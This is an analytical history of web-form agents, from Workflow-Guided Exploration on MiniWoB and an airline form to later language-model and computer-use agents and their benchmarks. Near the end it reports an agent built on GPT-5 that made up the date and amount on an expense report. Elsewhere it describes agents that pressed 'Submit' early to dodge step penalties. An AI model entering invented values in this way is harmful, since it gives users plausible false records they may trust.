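WGE beat cloning plus reinforcement learning by 42 percentage points on average. Both methods used the same network and ten demonstrations, so this is much better evidence for the exploration method than any comparison with the 2017 agent. Liu and colleagues found that some cloned agents pressed "Submit" before ticking all the boxes. This is probably because every demonstration contains that click, while the boxes vary. Other cloned agents repeatedly ticked and unticked the same box.

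The workflow policy only needs to succeed occasionally if the agent can practice as much as it needs to. It succeeded in 3% of *email-inbox* episodes, yet DOMNet reached 99%. On *click-checkboxes-soft*, the constraint language cannot express "a synonym of this word", but the policy sometimes ticked the right boxes anyway, and DOMNet could then learn the connection between the words. Pretrained word vectors, which place words with similar meanings close together, probably helped. The setup for Liu, Guu and colleagues' released code, *Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018), includes downloading one such set, GloVe.

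The workflow policy and WGE both scored 0% on *social-media-all*. The number of matching tweets varies, so a fixed sequence of steps from one demonstration will often be the wrong length, and DOMNet can't learn from the buffer if it contains no successes. The tie on *click-checkboxes-transfer* has a different cause. Training covers requests with at most three boxes, while the test includes requests with up to six. Finding more successes on short requests apparently did not help DOMNet handle longer ones.

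### The Alaska Airlines page

Liu and colleagues also tested WGE on their copy of Alaska Airlines' mobile search form, where an episode takes at least 11 actions. They kept FormWoB's partial credit for this task. According to OpenDILab's documentation, an agent that leaves a required field empty or navigates away gets a reward of −1.

On the original round-trip version, WGE earned an average reward of 0.97 after a single demonstration, while the best 2017 result was 0.57 with about 80 demonstrations. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether the older agent was tested on requests it had trained on or on new ones. DOMNet's simpler actions also account for some of the difference. One demonstration can be enough because every request has the same four fields, so the same sequence of steps works for all of them.

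The harder version adds a choice between one-way and return flights, a passenger counter and a seat class hidden in a folded section of the page. WGE earned 0.86 with ten demonstrations, but that score is difficult to interpret. An agent that gets exactly one of the seven fields wrong in every search would earn 6/7, or 0.86, and be useless to a traveler. An agent that fills in 93% of its searches perfectly and gets −1 for the rest would earn the same score, and a traveler would find it useful.

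Oddly, WGE did very well on a real airline's form but scored zero on MiniWoB's toy version. Partial credit may partly explain the difference, since the team had switched it off for MiniWoB, but they did not test this.

### What "100x" counts

The abstract of the 2018 paper puts the improvement in sample efficiency over behavioral cloning at "more than 100x". The samples here are demonstrations. Liu and colleagues trained DOMNet by cloning plus reinforcement learning on up to 1,000 demonstrations and compared it with WGE on ten, using four of the hardest tasks. The average test rewards, on a scale from −1 to 1, were:

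| Task | WGE, 10 | Cloning plus RL, 10 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Airlines, harder version | 0.86 | −1 | −0.84 | −0.76 | −0.85 |
| *click-checkboxes-large* | 0.68 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| *email-inbox-nl* | 0.86 | −0.44 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| *social-media* | 1 | −0.70 | −0.41 | −0.43 | −0.23 |

WGE outperformed behavioral cloning on all four tasks with a hundredth of the demonstrations, so the 100x claim holds for these tasks. It doesn't extend to easy tasks such as *click-checkboxes*, where cloning reached 98% with ten demonstrations. On the Alaska form, going from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations didn't meaningfully improve cloning. Cloning may never catch up there with any number of demonstrations, so a ratio like 100x means little for that task.

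The 100x figure also doesn't count the attempts in the browser that WGE uses in place of human recordings. An attempt in MiniWoB uses almost no resources, so the substitution is well worth making there. On a live airline site, where each attempt sends a real query, a method that needs fewer attempts and more recordings might be preferable.

### What people still had to supply

The 84% average covers only the half of the public MiniWoB tasks that DOMNet can handle with its two kinds of action. An agent limited to those actions can copy "Seattle" into a box, but it can't compose its own reply to an email.

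They also designed the constraint language by hand and kept it small. They expected its two main ideas, shared properties and spatial alignment, to suit games and robot navigation too, but they tested the language only on web pages. It fits forms well because designers usually put each label next to its input box. If the right element has no nearby text and no distinctive tag or style, the search loses most of its advantage.

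The workflow policy needs requests in the form of named fields, because constraints such as "type the value of the *to* field" refer to them. For *email-inbox-nl*, the team asked annotators to rephrase requests and turned the results into templates, such as "Email ⟨to⟩ the email I got from ⟨from⟩". During training, the workflow policy received both the fields and the sentence, while DOMNet received only the sentence. DOMNet then scored 93% on unseen sentences, so it did learn to work from English. The workflow policy's 0% on this task may mean only that it had no fields in the test. Templates supply the fields automatically, but someone would have to label them in requests that real users write. Liu and colleagues suggested constraints that work on the sentence directly, such as "the word after 'to'", and left this for future work.

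For each task, the team collected demonstrations and trained a new agent. Recording ten demonstrations for one form takes little work, but an agent that learned to search for flights on Alaska Airlines' site had no training on any other airline's site.

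## What later web agents kept and what they replaced

By 2018, an agent could learn to complete a web form from ten demonstrations, but it had to start over for each new form. Later researchers kept the tasks, the automatic scoring and, usually, some mix of demonstrations and reinforcement learning. The most important change was that most of them eventually stopped using small networks trained from scratch.

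### Easier practice or more demonstrations

WGE never succeeded on *book-flight* or *social-media-all*. A year later, in *Learning to Navigate the Web*, Izzeddin Gur and colleagues at Google solved *social-media-all* and a shortened version of *book-flight* without human demonstrations, mainly by making the reward less sparse. Let Φ(s) be the share of the elements on the correctly completed page that already match in state s. Whenever an action changed the page from s to s′, the agent earned an extra reward of

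γ(Φ(s′) − Φ(s)).

The flight form has three scored elements, so choosing the right date immediately earned about a third of a point. In other runs, a program that knew the answers filled in most of the form before the agent started, then filled in less as training went on.

The agent needed more than one aid to complete the flight form. With one or none, it learned to press "Submit" on its first step, because every step carried a small penalty and longer attempts failed too. When the team combined the extra reward with features that compare the words in the request with those on the page, the agent succeeded every time.

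"Without human demonstrations" is accurate but a little generous, because the extra reward requires knowing what the finished page should look like, which a MiniWoB script can supply but an airline's website can't. Gur and colleagues also trained a second network to invent requests that fit randomly completed forms, and this version reached 99%. Training that network still required correct pairs of requests and finished forms.

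DeepMind's Humphreys and colleagues instead collected more demonstrations, about 23,000 per task from 77 people, and returned to the 2017 method of cloning plus reinforcement learning. A single agent trained on 104 tasks matched the human average across them, with published scores averaging about 0.94. It did as well as people even on *book-flight*. With the same amount of practice per task, training on all 104 tasks together worked much better than training a separate agent for each.

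Scores from these papers are hard to compare because each team chose its own tasks. For example, Humphreys and colleagues list the Google agent at 100% on *book-flight*, but that agent only filled in the search form. The full task also requires picking the cheapest flight from the results.

### Language models try the same tasks

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, put a handful of demonstrations into the prompt of a language model, GPT-3.5, and did no training on the tasks. The model wrote a plan, looked for problems in it and revised it. For each step, it then turned a phrase such as "click the email from Bob" into a click on a specific element in the page's HTML. If the software couldn't execute the action, the model corrected it, up to three times.

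This agent beat the earlier ones on average over a selection of MiniWoB++ tasks. Like DOMNet, it clicked on elements instead of screen positions, but it could type any text, even text that was not in the request. Self-criticism may have contributed less than the method's name, "Recursive Criticism and Improvement", suggests. On separate arithmetic and common-sense questions, Kim and colleagues stopped the revisions as soon as the answer was correct. Without this check against the correct answers, the method did no better than a plain prompt on half of the question sets, and worse on the rest.

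*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave language models up to six attempts at each of 640 MiniWoB cases, ten from each of 64 task types. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 157 cases on its first attempt. Retrying alone brought its success rate to 87.3%. With VEX², a method in which the model reviews its failures and divides the remaining attempts among alternative plans, it reached 93.9%.

| Agent | Tasks | Training on those tasks | Average score |
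|---|---|---|---|
| DOMNet with WGE (2018) | 40 | 10 demonstrations each, plus RL | 84% |
| Humphreys and colleagues (2022) | 104 | about 23,000 demonstrations each, plus RL | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one attempt (Bai and colleagues) | 64 | none in the experiment | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with VEX², up to six attempts (Bai and colleagues) | 64 | none in the experiment | 94% |

The best score in this table has not risen since 2022. The main change is that researchers now need only a prompt for each task instead of thousands of recordings. Small language models still often fail the tasks. In *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached success rates of only 53% and 55% on MiniWoB++. In those agents, small add-on networks choose an action directly when their confidence is high enough, and otherwise the language model writes out the action. At a strict confidence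 threshold, the add-ons handled about 30% of the steps alone, and the success rate barely fell.

### Why pretraining helps with sparse rewards

Suppose a form takes 11 correct actions, the minimum on the Alaska Airlines page, and offers 20 choices at each step. An agent that chooses at random would complete it about once in 200 trillion attempts, while one that chooses correctly 70% of the time would complete it about once in 50. Reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to learn from, and only the second agent produces enough of them.

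A model pretrained on text and images starts much closer to the second case. Its training data includes many instructions, descriptions of travel bookings and pages of HTML, so it doesn't have to learn from rewards that "from" means the departure city or that people press "Search" last. DOMNet's word vectors gave it only a little of this knowledge. WGE also raised the chance of a correct action, but it needed demonstrations of each task.

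OpenAI followed this order with ChatGPT agent. Its staff discussed the training in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, a podcast episode from July 2025. Casey Chu, who worked on computer use, said the model had to manage "a basic completion of tasks" before reinforcement learning could begin. Getting it to that point took two or three years of work on understanding pages and their visual elements.

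### "World of Bits 2"

Chu confirmed the codename and traced the project back to 2017. When asked why the problem had become solvable, Chu credited scale. Chu guessed that compute, counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning, had grown by "100,000x or something", but also said "I don't know the multiplier".

More compute alone would not have made the original method work. Even with 100,000 times more compute, a laboratory that started at a thousand attempts per second would wait over 30,000 years on average for a random agent to earn its first reward on the 2018 airline form. The extra compute behind later agents must have helped mainly by giving them a better starting policy.

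Once the model had that starting policy, OpenAI trained it with a method similar to that of Shi and colleagues. According to Edward Sun, another member of the team, the model received tasks and a set of tools, and earned rewards for completing the tasks correctly and efficiently. Sun said the team could reliably improve the model on any task whose result they could grade. World of Bits was also built around the need for gradable results, and each of its three kinds of tasks was an attempt to meet that need.

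OpenAI's agents practiced on the live internet, using what Sun described as hundreds of thousands of virtual machines, whereas FormWoB's agents had practiced on recordings. Chu complained about sites being down and capacity limits, problems that recordings avoid. Picking a date from a calendar was still hard, and Isa Fulford, who came to the project from OpenAI's Deep Research team, called it "just the hardest task".

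### Was the project too early?

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told Patel that the project came "so early that we shouldn't have been working on that". He thinks an agent that mashes keys and clicks around in search of rewards "just won't learn", because the rewards are too sparse and the network lacks good representations of what it sees. Today's developers train computer-using agents on top of a language model, and he argued that the language model has to come first.

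This is too strong as a claim about learning. WGE learned many small web tasks from ten demonstrations each, and a real airline's form from one. Humphreys and colleagues later reached the human average with a network that learned its word representations from scratch, using a vocabulary of 370 words. Both teams used demonstrations to get around the sparse reward, so neither result contradicts what he said about unaided clicking.

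Karpathy's verdict is much more convincing as a claim about the goal he had set. The accountant-like agent he wanted would have to deal with unfamiliar forms and requests in ordinary language. The 2018 agents had to learn each task from scratch. The DeepMind agent covered many tasks, but only on MiniWoB's tiny pages and after training on thousands of hours of recordings. Only pretrained models removed the need for so many recordings.

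The project was early for building a useful agent, but that didn't make building its tasks a mistake. Other researchers kept using them for years, and laboratories returned to reinforcement learning on graded tasks once they had better models.

### Workflows as advice

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) also extracts workflows from past attempts, but uses a language model to write them. After the agent attempts a task, a model judges whether it succeeded. If so, a model picks out routines that might be useful again and replaces the details with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". The routines then go into the agent's prompt for later tasks on the same site.

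WGE needed rewards to determine which details of a recording would carry over, whereas a language model can usually infer this from a single example. In WGE, a workflow is a strict limit that applies only during the search, while in *Agent Workflow Memory* it is advice that the finished agent can follow or ignore.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. With GPT-4, the agent completed 35.5% of the tasks. The best earlier agent without site-specific human help completed 23.5%, and one with 14 workflows written by people completed 33.0%.

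They also tried turning each workflow into a single action that runs from start to finish regardless of what appears on the page. This failed on a flight booking, where typing "New York" brings up a list of nearby airports. A fixed sequence can't select the right airport because its steps are set before the list appears. WGE's workflows were less rigid because the policy applied each constraint to the current page at each step.

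Wang and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as an example of limiting an agent's actions and as the source of MiniWoB++. They say the idea of reusable workflows came from how people learn routines. The 2018 method was a precedent, but there is little sign that theirs grew out of it.

*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes *Agent Workflow Memory* for learning only from successes. But learning from failures doesn't reliably help. Bai and colleagues tested three existing methods in which a model takes notes on its failed attempts, and each did worse than simply trying again in at least one setting. A failed attempt often has several possible explanations, and a note about the wrong one can mislead all the remaining attempts.

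Advice drawn from past runs can also hurt a capable model. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups past runs by workflow and summarizes each group as a skill. It cites the 2018 paper only for MiniWoB++, one of its ten test environments. Across MiniWoB++ and another web benchmark, the method raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 15% to 41% but lowered DeepSeek-v3.2's from 48% to 34%. Both models improved on average across all ten environments.

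Human demonstrations are also still in use. In *OS-Marathon*, Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026) gave an agent one recording of a person handling part of a repetitive office job, such as entering receipts into an expense report. They stored the recording as a graph of steps and showed the agent the part that matched its next planned action. The agent's success rate on subtasks, such as entering one receipt completely, rose from 25% to 41%. They cite neither of Liang's papers, so the similarity is not evidence of influence. The result suggests that a demonstration still helps a model that already knows what an expense report is, because every company has its own form.

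### What small pages no longer test

The Farama Foundation's version of MiniWoB++ has a Python interface that follows Gymnasium, a standard format for reinforcement learning environments. Researchers can also run the tasks through BrowserGym, a framework that gives several web benchmarks a common interface. But MiniWoB++ is now often a secondary test. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports its MiniWoB++ experiments in an appendix and bases its main results on web research, office tools and command-line work.

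Small pages are still good for controlled comparisons, but the results may not hold on larger sites. In *ContractSkill* (2026), a GLM model's success rate on 20 MiniWoB tasks rose from 61.5% to 66.5% when it wrote itself a procedure for each task. On VisualWebArena, which has realistic sites and tasks that depend on images, the same approach lowered its success rate from 12.5% to 9.4%. A Qwen model also improved on MiniWoB and got worse on VisualWebArena, with a much larger drop. Procedures that the agent could repair did better than these unrepaired ones on both benchmarks.

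WebArena's sites also have working servers, so they can respond to requests that nobody recorded, which FormWoB could not do. Benchmarks on live sites still face the problem that led Shi and colleagues to record theirs, which is that the sites change. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) puts current agents' success rate at about 85–90% on WebVoyager, a live-site benchmark, counting only tasks that can still be completed.

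The first GPT-4 agents completed about 14% of tasks on WebArena, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites a specialized system that reached 61.7% about eighteen months later. In November 2026, the *NorthCUA Technical Report* gave results for three computer-use models on WebArena-Verified, a revised version that also has 812 tasks. After reinforcement learning, the models completed 67.2%, 70.4% and 73.9% of tasks. The two smaller models had already reached 64% and 68% after supervised training, so reinforcement learning added only two or three points. The largest model completed one task that took 93 decisions, several times as many as any task in the 2018 experiments. Tasks that spanned several websites remained harder.

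Liang has also worked on measuring agents like these. He and 30 co-authors wrote the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2026), which, according to Bai and colleagues, standardizes tests across models, benchmarks and the software that surrounds a model.

Agents still do worse than people at long, repetitive office work. *OS-Marathon* has 100 such tasks, which take roughly 50 to 200 steps each. With its built-in computer use, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, filled in 68% of individual fields correctly, compared with 88% for people, and completed 51% of subtasks, compared with 81%. The gap is wider for subtasks because one wrong field makes a whole receipt wrong, just as one wrong date makes a flight search wrong.

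Wu and colleagues also describe how an agent built on the older GPT-5 failed when asked to complete an expense report. It clicked the prominent "Upload Receipt" button before opening any receipt, then made up the date and the amount. Some of the cloned agents of 2018 had pressed "Submit" before ticking all the boxes, but an unfinished form is easier to notice than a plausible false entry.
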